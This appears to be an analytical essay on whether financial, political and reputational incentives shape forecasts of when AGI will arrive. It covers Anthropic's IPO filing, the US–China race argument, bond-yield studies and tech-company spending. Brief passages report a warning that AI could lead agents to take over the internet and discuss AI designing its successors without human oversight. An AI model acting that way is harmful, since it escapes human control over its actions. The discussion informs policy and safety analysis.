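The date supported requests that would help Anthropic's business. The company asked the government to adopt AI faster, to aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027, and to tighten controls on exports of advanced chips, which would hold back Chinese rivals. The 2027 power target would make little sense if powerful AI were due in 2045, but the requests were also natural if Anthropic sincerely expected it in 2027.

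Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft registration for its IPO on 1 June 2026 and published the full filing on 26 October. The filing says that "Powerful AI" can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains and will run for weeks with little or no human help. *Anthropic's IPO pitch embraces AI's promise and peril*, Reuters' account of the draft in The Straits Times, puts this technology "on the horizon" and gives no year. Legal caution could explain the lack of a date, since a date in a prospectus exposes a company to far more risk than one in a letter to policymakers.

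In the filing, Anthropic still tells investors that much depends on fast progress. In Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. According to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, an amended version says the company may soon reach its own threshold for sharply accelerated AI-driven progress. None of its current models had been found to cross that threshold, and Anthropic did not expect to be able to let Claude safely design its successors without meaningful human oversight.

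CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that risk factors fill 93 of the filing's 335 pages and include "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Companies routinely list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves in court, so the warnings aren't necessarily sincere, even though telling investors that the product might end civilisation is an odd way to raise money. Investors can also learn from the warnings how powerful Anthropic expects its products to become.

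Amodei has given short dates elsewhere. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that in September 2026, weeks before the public filing, he warned that within six to twelve months AI could be capable of leading a swarm of agents that takes over the entire internet. That is a narrower ability than AGI, and he also called for the whole industry to slow down, which makes the warning hard to see as a straightforward sales pitch.

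### An investor's two-word forecast

Investors publish early dates too. One of the nine forecasts in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The publisher is Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm. State of AI Report describes itself as independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, but a firm that invests in AI start-ups still benefits when people expect AI to become more valuable.

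The other eight forecasts are much more specific, so readers can at least imagine the evidence that would settle them. One is that an AI agent will halve its failure rate on new tasks after a month of work for customers, without an upgrade to its model. Another is that an autonomous AI team will beat human-led research on models, given equal time and computing power.

"AGI 2027" has no such conditions. The glossary of the previous year's report (Benaich, 2025) used "AGI" for machines that could match humans. If that definition still applies, it doesn't specify which humans the machines must match, at what tasks or how reliably. The report's editors will also grade the forecast themselves. They marked one 2018 prediction, that deep learning would continue to dominate discussion, as "partial" and noted that it was not entirely clear how to evaluate it.

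The lack of a definition doesn't make the forecast insincere. The report includes its misses as well as its hits, which is more accountability than most chief executives offer. But a two-word forecast can make a headline without being specific enough for anyone to check.

### Do near dates fit the theory of "deep hype"?

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that the uncertainty around AGI is valuable to the people promoting it. He calls this "deep hype". Its promoters promise a transformation of civilisation at some undefined time, so almost nothing that happens now can prove them wrong. Investment can therefore continue for much longer than with ordinary hype, which surrounds a particular product and fades when the product disappoints.

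In his account, much of AGI's appeal to investors comes from its vagueness. Because nobody knows exactly what AGI will be or do, investors with very different hopes can support the same company. If one use fails, the company can promise another. A drug such as insulin has a defined purpose, so its failure would be much harder to explain away. Real progress also makes the larger promise more credible, as when ChatGPT's success made it easier to believe that scaling would lead all the way to AGI.

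The early dates given in 2024 and 2025 seem to contradict the theory. Musk's forecast was for the end of 2025, less than two years away, and Anthropic told the government what its systems would be able to do and roughly when. Such statements look more like ordinary hype or ordinary forecasts, because people can soon check them against what happened.

Belsunces Gonçalves anticipates part of this objection when he says that promoters present AGI as near enough to need money now but distant enough that nobody has to deliver it yet. Amodei's 2024 statement that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 or much later fits this description, since no outcome would contradict it. But an honest forecaster who was very uncertain would say the same thing. The difference between the two is whether they attach probabilities, as Amodei later did.

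The theory is less convincing on why dates moved. Belsunces Gonçalves writes that changing timelines often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure, but he supports this with a few quotations and doesn't compare their timing with funding rounds or new results. He also writes that an open letter from March 2023 came six days after a Senate hearing that May, when it actually came almost two months before the hearing. If distant promises, near promises and promises that combine the two all count as deep hype, it is hard to say what pattern of dates would be evidence against the theory.

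His description of AGI as lacking a clear path to profit is also dated. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from products short of AGI. That doesn't show that AGI will be profitable, but investors now have sales to consider as well as predictions.

The term "deep hype" therefore fits undated promises, and forecasts like "AGI 2027" that name no abilities, better than a dated forecast with a list of abilities. Such a list lets people check the forecast, so companies that wanted to avoid being checked would have done better not to publish it.

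### Motive, sincerity and error

A financial motive makes an early date weaker evidence that AGI is near. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a company has seen strong internal signs that AGI will arrive within three years. Suppose also that its chief executive would announce a three-year date 90% of the time with such signs and 60% of the time without them, because the announcement helps to raise money. Hearing the announcement should raise your estimate from 20% to only about 27%. If someone with no financial stake saw the same internal results, and would give that date 90% of the time with strong signs and 10% of the time without them, hearing it from that person should raise your estimate to about 69%.

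These numbers are invented, but they show why the motive is a reason to give the forecast less weight rather than believe the opposite. Even the heavily discounted announcement raises the estimate a little.

An executive who gains from giving early dates may still believe them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Fortune (2025) that optimists are more likely to join AI companies. They might therefore give early dates without any pressure from investors. In Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025), Amodei explains that he has wanted to speak more forcefully and publicly about powerful systems as they have come closer. He may be right about himself, though people are not always good judges of how their interests affect their beliefs.

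*AGI Hype* argues that regulators who prepare for AGI may neglect problems with today's products, such as copyright and transparency, and that companies also profit from this neglect if AGI never comes. The essay concedes that evidence about incentives cannot establish anyone's intentions. A commenter added that AGI might still be imminent even if dishonest people gain from predicting it. A founder who expects AGI in three years and one who only claims to will show investors the same calculation, and either could be right.

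## Rivalry, reputation and politics

People without an AI company to finance can also gain from AGI forecasts. Predicting an early date can help an official win a bigger budget or a campaigner attract attention, while predicting a late one can protect an academic's reputation or a government's plan to sell chips abroad.

### The race argument

The main political argument that relies on an early date has three steps:

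1. A rival may build AGI soon.
2. Whoever builds it first will gain a lasting advantage.
3. We therefore have to move now.

The rival can be a company or a country. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin finds all three steps in the U.S. strategy of developing AI as fast as possible at home while denying chips to China.

Each step of the argument is more persuasive if AGI is near. A Chinese project that needs 30 more years can't justify an emergency budget this year, and a lasting advantage is more plausible if AGI comes too suddenly for anyone to catch up.

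An invented example shows how much the benefit of rushing depends on when AGI arrives. A country racing a rival to develop AGI can work carefully or rush. It values winning at 100 points and a catastrophe in which people lose control of the AI at zero. Rushing raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20%. If AGI is three years away, rushing also raises the country's chance of being first from 50% to 70%. If AGI is 20 years away, the rival has time to respond, and the chance rises only to 52%.

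| Strategy | Expected points if a rival's victory is worth 20 | If it is worth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Develop carefully | 57 | 76 |
| Rush, AGI 3 years away | 61 | 70 |
| Rush, AGI 20 years away | 49 | 65 |

A crash programme to build AGI is worthwhile only if AGI is near and a rival building it first would be very bad, so anyone who wants one has to convince people of both.

The table also assumes that the rival doesn't react. If both sides rush, each again has a 50% chance of being first, but the risk of catastrophe is still at least 20%. If a rival's victory is worth 20 points, each side can then expect at most 48, compared with 57 if both are careful. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that the assumptions behind a race to superintelligence also make it self-defeating. For example, a rival who expects the winner to dominate the world has a strong reason to attack before anyone wins.

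AI Impacts distinguishes between people racing and incentives that make racing the best selfish strategy. Many people are trying to build AI very fast, but that doesn't show that going fast is in their interest.

Another argument for developing AGI quickly doesn't depend on winning the race. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Sarah Kreps argues that the long period of uncertainty before AGI is dangerous because governments may misjudge each other, so a faster arrival could be safer. In the same collection, Miles Brundage warns that the rush is already leading developers to cut corners.

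### From OpenAI to Washington

OpenAI began with an argument for beating Google to AI. In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if humanity was going to develop AI anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. They co-founded OpenAI that December. But in its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, such as one with a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

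According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the researchers who left OpenAI to found Anthropic were alarmed by how fast OpenAI was progressing. Anthropic has since argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, developers who care about safety should be at the frontier. This argument also depends on expecting AGI fairly soon, because someone who expected it in 2080 could work on safety at a university for decades without building frontier models.

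In 2017 the Chinese government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. That year Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. Transformer reports that one official later concluded the warning was a sales pitch.

Transformer describes how three ideas spread among US policymakers after ChatGPT's release: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever built it first would dominate. In late 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build AGI (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*). Aschenbrenner argued the same year that a healthy American lead would also make AI safer, because the country could use part of that lead for safety research.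 Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed both that China would not start a war to prevent an American victory and that Washington would use its lead for safety.

The belief that AGI would arrive soon came before much of the policy on the AI race. US officials had worried about Chinese AI since 2017, but their interest in AGI grew after ChatGPT's release. So the forecasts probably influenced the policy at least as much as the reverse.

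People can also invoke a race without predicting AGI. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting uses of AI such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. The Trump administration called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", but several of its officials rejected the idea that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, took winning to mean that the world would run on American technology. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds that officials and AI companies use the arms race as a reason to minimise regulation, whatever the goal of the race is.

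Race rhetoric therefore does not explain the movement of forecasts very well. It was loud throughout 2025, when forecasters' dates mostly moved later.

### Whether China is racing

Research on race rhetoric predates the current AI boom. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018) considered the risks of both talking about a race and actually having one. They warned that competitors might neglect safety and governance, and that conflict might become more likely. They recommended looking for ways to describe AI development that would encourage cooperation.

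In a 2025 paper, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the story of a US-China race for global dominance began as a fiction and largely remains one. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as writing that almost everyone promoting the stronger versions of this story is in the West, and that many of them benefit through investments or looser regulation. He thinks the actual race to AGI is mainly between American companies.

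Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most influential Chinese policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought current methods were probably not enough to reach it. They also wrote that the government had not made AGI a national target and was concentrating on getting businesses to adopt AI. An article in Transformer adds that Beijing had made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, as a serious state project would need to. The two accounts are not independent, because the Transformer article draws on a paper that its author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

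Those who think the race is real can point to the heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba, who have all said they want to build AGI. In the autumn of 2025, Alibaba's chief executive gave a speech about superintelligence. ChinaTalk's *Alibaba Gets AGI-pilled* took it as a sign that major Chinese companies were starting to set out grand visions of their own. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) describes the speech as a challenge to the common belief that China cares only about practical applications. China's latest five-year plan, from March 2026, also includes exploring ways to develop general AI.

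Chinese policy could change faster than the US could respond, and a secret programme would not appear in a published plan. But Chinese companies have had far less to spend. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) argues that the contest is not a race and is not worth pursuing. Graylin accepts that the competition and its risks are real but questions other parts of the story.

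The evidence supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's account of what Beijing has done so far, but it is less useful for predicting what Beijing will do. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if enough Americans insist that it is already racing.

An American company has an incentive to give early dates for artificial general intelligence whether it fears a foreign rival or another American company, because early dates support the claim that there is no time to lose.

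### "The AI Timelines Scam"

In 2019 Jessica Taylor, a former researcher at MIRI, argued more generally that social and financial pressure was shortening timelines. She gave three main reasons in her post "The AI Timelines Scam".

One argument is that predictions of a near breakthrough attract funding. In 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram said that a simulated human brain was possible within ten years. The European Union later put large sums into his Human Brain Project, which did not produce such a simulation.

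Fear of falling behind also spreads. In 1982 Japan began a project to build "fifth generation" computers with artificial intelligence, and Americans used it to argue for more AI spending at home. The Japanese project is now better known for its failure.

Taylor also argued that the field treats its critics badly. She quoted hostile Twitter replies to Gary Marcus, a psychologist who doubts that deep learning, the neural-network approach behind today's AI, can reach AGI without major additions.

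She was also suspicious of secrecy, such as an organisation's claim that its reasons for a short timeline were too dangerous to publish, because nobody outside could check them. As evidence that the pressures mattered, she cited a survey in which 73% of technology executives expected an AI "singularity" within ten years.

Scott Alexander agreed in the comments that businesses were probably too optimistic, for about the reasons Taylor gave. But he said that most of the people he knew who argued for short timelines worked at non-profits, and that many of those she criticised were AI professors. He saw industry's bias as no reason to reject their arguments unless they had taken their dates from it.

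Alexander also thought that someone could write an equally convincing essay about bias towards long timelines. If so, Taylor's examples should hardly change anyone's mind. Suppose a determined writer has a 95% chance of finding such examples if the overall bias is towards short timelines, and a 90% chance if it is towards long ones. A reader who started at even odds should then think it only about 51% likely that the bias is towards short timelines. Alexander suggested asking AI researchers what they would feel uncomfortable saying, which would give evidence about bias in both directions.

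He also objected to the word "scam", because it suggests deliberate deception when people may be honestly reporting biased reasoning. He later developed this point in the post "Against Lie Inflation".

Taylor answered that she was not arguing that businesses were wrong and the opposite was therefore true. She also did not think conscious lying was essential, since a pyramid scheme works the same way whether or not its operator knows it is one. She accepted that pressure to agree with mainstream opinion would favour medium and long timelines, but said she could not honestly have written an equally good essay about bias in that direction. Another commenter questioned whether non-profits and academics were as disinterested as Alexander implied, since they sell advice and people want more of it about a technology that seems both powerful and dangerous.

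The evidence about critics was the weakest part of the post. One researcher Taylor quoted said the quotation lacked context, and Taylor added a note. Another commenter thought people had objected to Marcus's tweet because he seemed to be claiming credit for an old idea, not because he had criticised deep learning.

In a discussion of secrecy, a commenter who worked at MIRI compared AGI with nuclear weapons. Someone who thinks two techniques could be combined into AGI might bring it closer by saying so. Another participant proposed, as a compromise, that forecasters publish their dates and say roughly how much of their reasoning they were withholding. Readers would still have to trust the withheld reasoning, but they would know roughly how much of it there was.

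About six years later, one commenter returned to the discussion and admitted they had been far too pessimistic about AI's practical impact. Whatever their incentives, the people promoting AI in 2019 had been right that others were underrating it. Taylor's account of the pressures may still be right, but we can't judge whether a forecast is accurate from the forecaster's motives alone.

### Reasons to give a late date

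AI researchers in 2019 had a good reason to be cautious in public. AI had gone through several "winters", when funding collapsed after researchers failed to deliver what they promised. A commenter replying to Taylor said that the field associated short timelines with hype and long ones with scientific respectability, especially among people who remembered those years. The commenter listed senior researchers who had said publicly that AGI was far off, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Both have since moved their forecasts much earlier.

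Predicting AGI within five years is riskier for an academic's reputation than predicting it in fifty, because the academic will probably have retired before the longer forecast can be checked. In 2025, a PhD student told Field and colleagues about a similar pressure, the risk of being taken for a crackpot.

Some sceptics also have something to promote. Marcus has written books about the limits of current AI, and in 2019 he started a robotics company with Rodney Brooks, another well-known sceptic. Yann LeCun, who has long argued that language models will not lead to human-level AI, left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that takes a different approach. In Beijing, Zhu Songchun runs an institute for general AI and argues that AGI must be able to interact with the physical world. All of them may have chosen their work because of their beliefs, as many optimists did. But their programmes will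 look much less important if language models reach AGI first.

Governments and chip companies can also benefit from forecasts that AGI is far off. Selling advanced chips to China helps a rival get AGI if it is near and would give its owner lasting dominance, but the same sales spread American technology if AGI is distant. Nvidia, which makes the chips, has called export controls misguided. Sriram Krishnan, a White House AI adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". He was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that campaigned against AI safety regulation in California. He may well have believed what he said, but it suited an administration that wanted more chip exports and fewer rules.

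These pressures also suggest a less sinister reason why public forecasts have moved closer. If ChatGPT made it respectable to discuss AGI, people who already had short timelines could start to admit them, which would have weakened a bias towards late dates in public forecasts. This can't be the whole explanation, because dates also moved closer in AI Impacts' survey of researchers, who had little reason to hide what they thought. It could still account for part of the change in named, public predictions, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

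### What experts think their colleagues believe

If people hide their short timelines, experts should underestimate how common such views are among their colleagues. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) found this kind of underestimate for a different forecast, in a February and March 2025 survey of 67 people about "digital minds", defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. Participants were told to count only systems with a capacity for welfare at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

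The participants estimated how likely such a mind was to exist by 2040 and guessed the median answer of the other experts in their group. More accurate guesses earned them more money, so they had a reason to take the question seriously.

| Group | People | Average guess of the group's median | Actual median |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research and policy experts | 18 | 32% | 50% |
| Digital minds researchers | 18 | 42% | 50.5% |
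| Philosophers, scientists and social scientists | 20 | 33.2% | 35% |
| Professional forecasters | 7 | 30.4% | 15% |
| No specific expertise | 4 | 32% | 31.5% |

The AI experts underestimated their group by 18 percentage points, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance (p = 0.01). Caviola and Saad suggest that social or professional pressure may stop people from expressing short timelines for digital minds, which would make such views seem rarer than they are. They also suggest that participants may have believed they knew something their colleagues didn't, or that their colleagues were too conservative. The survey may also have attracted people who expected digital minds early, and participants may not have allowed for this when they guessed.

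The other groups' answers weaken the case for hidden beliefs. Four of the five groups guessed between 30% and 34%, although their actual medians ranged from 15% to 50%. Perhaps most participants had only a vague idea of what experts in general believed and gave about the same number whichever group they belonged to. That would explain why the AI experts guessed too low and the forecasters too high, even if no one hid their beliefs.

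The result also doesn't automatically apply to AGI. Someone could be sure that AGI will arrive by 2030 and still doubt that it will feel anything. People may also find it more embarrassing to predict conscious machines than capable ones, and if so, they would hide their views on AGI less. To test whether researchers are keeping quiet about AGI, surveyors would have to ask them when they expect it, when they think their colleagues expect it and, as Alexander proposed, what they feel unable to say.

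### Safety organisations and missed dates

Organisations that warn about AI have more reason to give early dates than academics do. A donor or a minister with many other problems is more likely to act on a danger expected in 2029 than on one expected in 2070. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophes that now calls itself Coefficient Giving, has funded AI policy work at RAND and at CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. It also funded a programme that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies. It is the main funder of Transformer, an outlet that has reported on how AGI fears spread in Washington and therefore shares a backer with some of the organisations involved.

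A safety organisation can also concentrate on early dates without believing they are likely. Suppose researchers will have done 500 person-years of safety work if AGI comes in five years, and 5,000 if it comes in 25. Suppose also that an extra person-year is worth less the more work others have already done, and is ten times as valuable in the early case. If the early date has a 20% chance and the late one 80%, preparing for the early date is still worth 2.5 times as much (0.2 × 10 compared with 0.8 × 1). Outsiders who see an organisation planning for AGI in 2031 may wrongly conclude that it expects AGI by then.

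Forecasters who publish a specific date can lose credibility when it passes or they change it. After the AI 2027 team gave later dates, the blog Internet of Bugs, in *Doomer-Described Artificial SuperIntelligence is an Anti-Science Pseudo-Religion*, complained that such forecasters "just move the timeline and insist that they're still correct". Good forecasters should change their forecasts in response to evidence, but readers can easily take a year in a title as a promise.

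Even an honest warning about AGI will often look like a false alarm. An organisation that correctly sees a 20% chance of AGI within three years should tell people, but there is an 80% chance that the three years will pass without it. The group that gives the earliest date may get most of the attention at first, but everyone who works on the problem shares the later loss of trust. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* suggests that a crash in AI investment could hurt the reputation of effective altruism, a movement that supports much AI safety work, by making imminent AGI less credible.

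Some campaigners try to avoid this risk by relying less on dates. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns to halt frontier AI development, has argued that a good policy should make sense across a wide range of timelines. She has seen people abandon projects that would have had their greatest effect around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. A critic replied that careful forecasts had brought AGI to the attention of people in government who would otherwise have worked on something else.

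## What markets and conduct reveal about belief

People can name an early date for AGI while risking little, but acting on that date can be expensive. Someone who expects AGI in three years has reason to save, borrow and invest differently from someone who expects it in 2050, so behaviour is a useful check on whether people mean the dates they give. Bond markets are the largest record of this behaviour because they show what investors all over the world do with their money.

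### Why interest rates should rise before AGI

In January 2023 the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that financial markets did not expect transformative AI for decades. Their evidence was the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. People have less reason to save if they expect AI to make them much richer in ten years, or to kill them by then. Those who expect to be richer also have more reason to borrow. Either expectation should therefore let lenders charge more, which would raise long-term real rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because hopes of AI profits could raise them while fear of extinction would lower them.

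The simplest version of the argument is a formula called the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is the expected growth of people's consumption, ρ is their impatience, including the chance of dying, and σ measures how much they want to even out their spending over time. If ρ is 1%, σ is 1 and growth is 2%, the real rate is 3%. If everyone were certain that AI would raise growth to 30% a year, the real rate would be 31%.

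Actual rates were far lower than that. At the end of 2022 the US government paid a real rate of 1.6% on 30-year bonds. Chow and colleagues put several timelines into a version of the formula that allows for uncertainty. They assumed that transformative AI has a 15% chance of killing everyone and otherwise raises growth to 30% a year.

| Chance of transformative AI | Predicted rise in the 30-year real rate |
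|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043, based on Cotra's 2022 forecast | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13 points |

Real rates in their data had never exceeded 5%, so they concluded that investors gave transformative AI a very low chance of arriving within ten years.

The formula needs evidence that rates follow expected growth. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the same economists compared real rates with professional forecasters' expectations in dozens of countries. When expected growth rose by one percentage point, the real rate rose by about half a point on average. This supports the direction of the effect, but it would cut the 28-point rise in the example to about 15. The data also contain nothing like an AI boom, and Chow and colleagues left out cases where expected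 growth changed by more than half a point from one survey to the next, so their data give little support for applying the result to a jump of 28 points.

There is no comparable evidence for extinction risk. The closest evidence concerns individuals' own risk of death. In Malawi, for example, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their life expectancy.

### Rates have risen, but for several reasons

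The 30-year real rate has roughly doubled since that argument appeared. It was 2.75% at the end of March 2026, when Basil Halperin discussed it in the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). He called this the highest level in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He thinks the rate rules out a strong market belief in 30% growth any time soon, but that it is hard to tell from it whether investors expect 5% growth rather than 2% or 3%. By 23 November the rate had reached 3.19%, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026).

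That is 1.6 points higher than at the end of 2022. If AI explained the whole increase, the economists' model would imply that investors now see a roughly 25% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But Reuters' *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026) attributes much of the rise to heavy borrowing by governments and AI companies. Even an investor who does not expect AGI will demand more interest when Alphabet and Meta compete with the US Treasury for loans. Part of the increase therefore reflects the technology companies' plans, regardless of what bond investors believe about AGI.

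People could easily misread these movements, as one week in November shows. Between 9 and 13 November the 10-year real rate jumped from 2.66% to 2.91%, and in the same week the AI Futures Project published its sharpest revision of the year. Another report in the German series, *US-Anleihen*, instead attributes the jump to investors expecting the US central bank to raise rates.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r∗?*, tested whether AI news had raised the natural rate, the real interest rate that would prevail without temporary disturbances. Many estimates show this rate rising by about one percentage point since 2020. They added up its movements in the three days around each major AI release. If AI news had caused the rise, the total should have been positive, but their four estimates of the natural rate fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35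 percentage points.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) is the most detailed study of model release dates. The original version covered releases from 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 update covers 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model.

They measured how bond yields, the returns investors get at current prices, changed around the releases, and compared this with changes around 5,000 sets of randomly chosen dates. Yields fell around the releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Over the 15 trading days before and after a release, a result this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time, after correcting for the number of bonds tested. Over 30 days on each side, the figure was 13%.

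The fall in yields is the opposite of what Chow and colleagues' argument predicts. Andrews and Farboodi also divided the releases by how the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved around each date. The forecast moved earlier for 17 releases, and the fall in yields was concentrated around those. It moved later for the other 13, but yields didn't rise.

A simple model implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points, or about 1.5 points over 30 releases. It seems unlikely that improvements in AI made investors that much more pessimistic about growth. Alternatively, the model implies that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of extinction or limitless abundance by about 0.1 points, which is no more plausible. Andrews and Farboodi therefore consider explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect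 faster growth.

One explanation is that AI makes US government debt safer. Lustig, Kung and Paron, in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, point out that faster growth raises tax revenue far more than it raises government spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US debt. But if investors had become less worried about a default, insurance against one should have become cheaper, and Andrews and Farboodi found no strong pattern of that kind.

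Another explanation concerns who gains from AI. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the summary of a paper by Caleb Maresca, in whose model growth rises from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. Owners of risky assets such as shares gain most from AI. People who mainly hold safe bonds may gain little and expect their wages to fall, so they want to save more. Responding to a similar objection, Chow and colleagues had argued that market prices mostly reflect the wishes of the wealthy, who would want to spend some of their future gains early.

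Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell around releases of closed models, which only their developers can run, but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. This fits Maresca's explanation, since closed models may concentrate profits more among a few owners.

Uncertainty could also hide a belief in fast growth. If growth might vary widely, with a variance of v, the formula becomes

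r = ρ + σg − ½σ²v

Suppose ρ is 1%, σ is 1, and expected growth rises from 2% to 10%, but with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. The last term is then ½ × 0.4², or 8%, and the real rate is 3%, the same as with certain growth of 2%. The rate stays the same because people who might become much richer or much poorer save in case things go badly.

The bond study has a statistical weakness too. Its 30 windows of 61 trading days overlap, since they total 1,830 days and the whole period has only about 800. A typical day therefore falls within about two windows. Andrews and Farboodi separate the releases' effects by assuming that they are all the same. Their main result remains statistically significant when any single release is left out, but not when certain sets of two or three are.

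The study is decent evidence that bond investors react to AI news, but it doesn't show when they expect AGI. It also weakens the earlier argument from interest rates, because if good news about AI can lower yields, low yields are not a reliable sign that investors think AGI is far away.

### Could investors simply be wrong?

In reply to the objection that bond traders may know little about AI, Chow and colleagues argue that such ignorance would be very expensive. In early 2023, private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds, whose value would fall by roughly 4% for every one-percentage-point rise in interest rates. A three-point rise would cost them about $2 trillion, around half of it on bonds with more than ten years to run. Anyone who expected such a rise could profit by betting against those bonds, and enough such bets would push rates up immediately.

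But the bet pays only when other investors change their minds. If they take ten years, the person betting against them may run out of money first. If they change their minds only weeks before AGI arrives, the winnings may come too late to be much use, because AGI would soon either make everyone rich or kill them. Chow and colleagues accept that the bet is risky but doubt that investors would fail to notice until the last moment. They also suggest borrowing now at low interest rates, which makes sense even if other investors never change their minds. Few people can borrow much on those terms, though, since banks want monthly repayments whatever the borrower expects to happen.

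At least one person who expected AGI soon acted on that belief. Chow and colleagues report that Paul Christiano had written publicly about betting against 30-year government bonds. A fund they suggested betting against would lose about 20% of its value for each percentage-point rise in interest rates, so the increase since the end of 2022 would have cut its price by roughly 30%. Someone who bet against the fund because of AI could have made money even if AI had little to do with the rise in rates.

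### Three trillion dollars of commitments

Technology companies act much more as if artificial general intelligence is near than bond investors do. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion to future spending, according to a Bloomberg count that The Next Web reported in October 2026. The total covers data centres, equipment, energy and leases of up to 30 years, along with some unrelated items.

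Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, use the same five companies' spending to infer what those companies expect. Their capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025 and was forecast to reach $755 billion in 2026. The 2026 figure is about 2.4% of US economic output, compared with about 1.5% at the peak of the telecommunications boom in the late 1990s.

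Wachter and Wachter calculate that productivity in the AI sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7 to justify the spending they expect for 2027. By itself, this would add about five percentage points to US economic output by 2030. That would be an extraordinary boom, but it is a little over one point a year, far below the 30% annual growth in the interest-rate example, so the spending makes sense without AGI.

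Their more dramatic scenarios, which add up to 58 points by 2030, assume further jumps in productivity. They chose the odds of those jumps partly to match the AI industry's own forecasts, so these scenarios aren't independent evidence that the forecasts are right.

A company might also spend heavily while thinking that AGI soon is unlikely. Suppose a data centre costs $100 billion and would earn $80 billion from ordinary customers, in today's money. If AGI arrives while the chips are still useful, it would earn $1 trillion. With a probability p of AGI, the project breaks even when

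1,000p + 80(1 − p) = 100,

which gives p ≈ 2%. A chief executive who is 97% sure that AGI won't come in time should still build it. If the data centre would earn $110 billion from ordinary customers, it is worth building even with no chance of AGI at all.

Anthropic's share price is just as ambiguous. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, and AP reported that the stock rose 17% that day, valuing Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion. At the offer price it was worth about $1.5 trillion. Two investors with completely different beliefs could have paid that:

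- One expects Anthropic to earn ordinary profits of $100 billion a year by 2031 and to be worth 25 times as much, or $2.5 trillion.
- The other gives it a 5% chance of building AGI by 2031 and being worth $50 trillion, and otherwise expects it to be worth nothing. On average, that is also $2.5 trillion.

With a required return of 10% a year, both would value the company today at about $1.55 trillion. The price also moved too much to be a good measure of anyone's timeline. According to Fortune, the shares fell below $83 within a week and were about 45% above it by 4 December.

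### Resignations, pauses and unreleased models

Staff at the leading AI companies have seen unreleased models that most investors have not, and some of them gave up their jobs in the autumn of 2026. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken".

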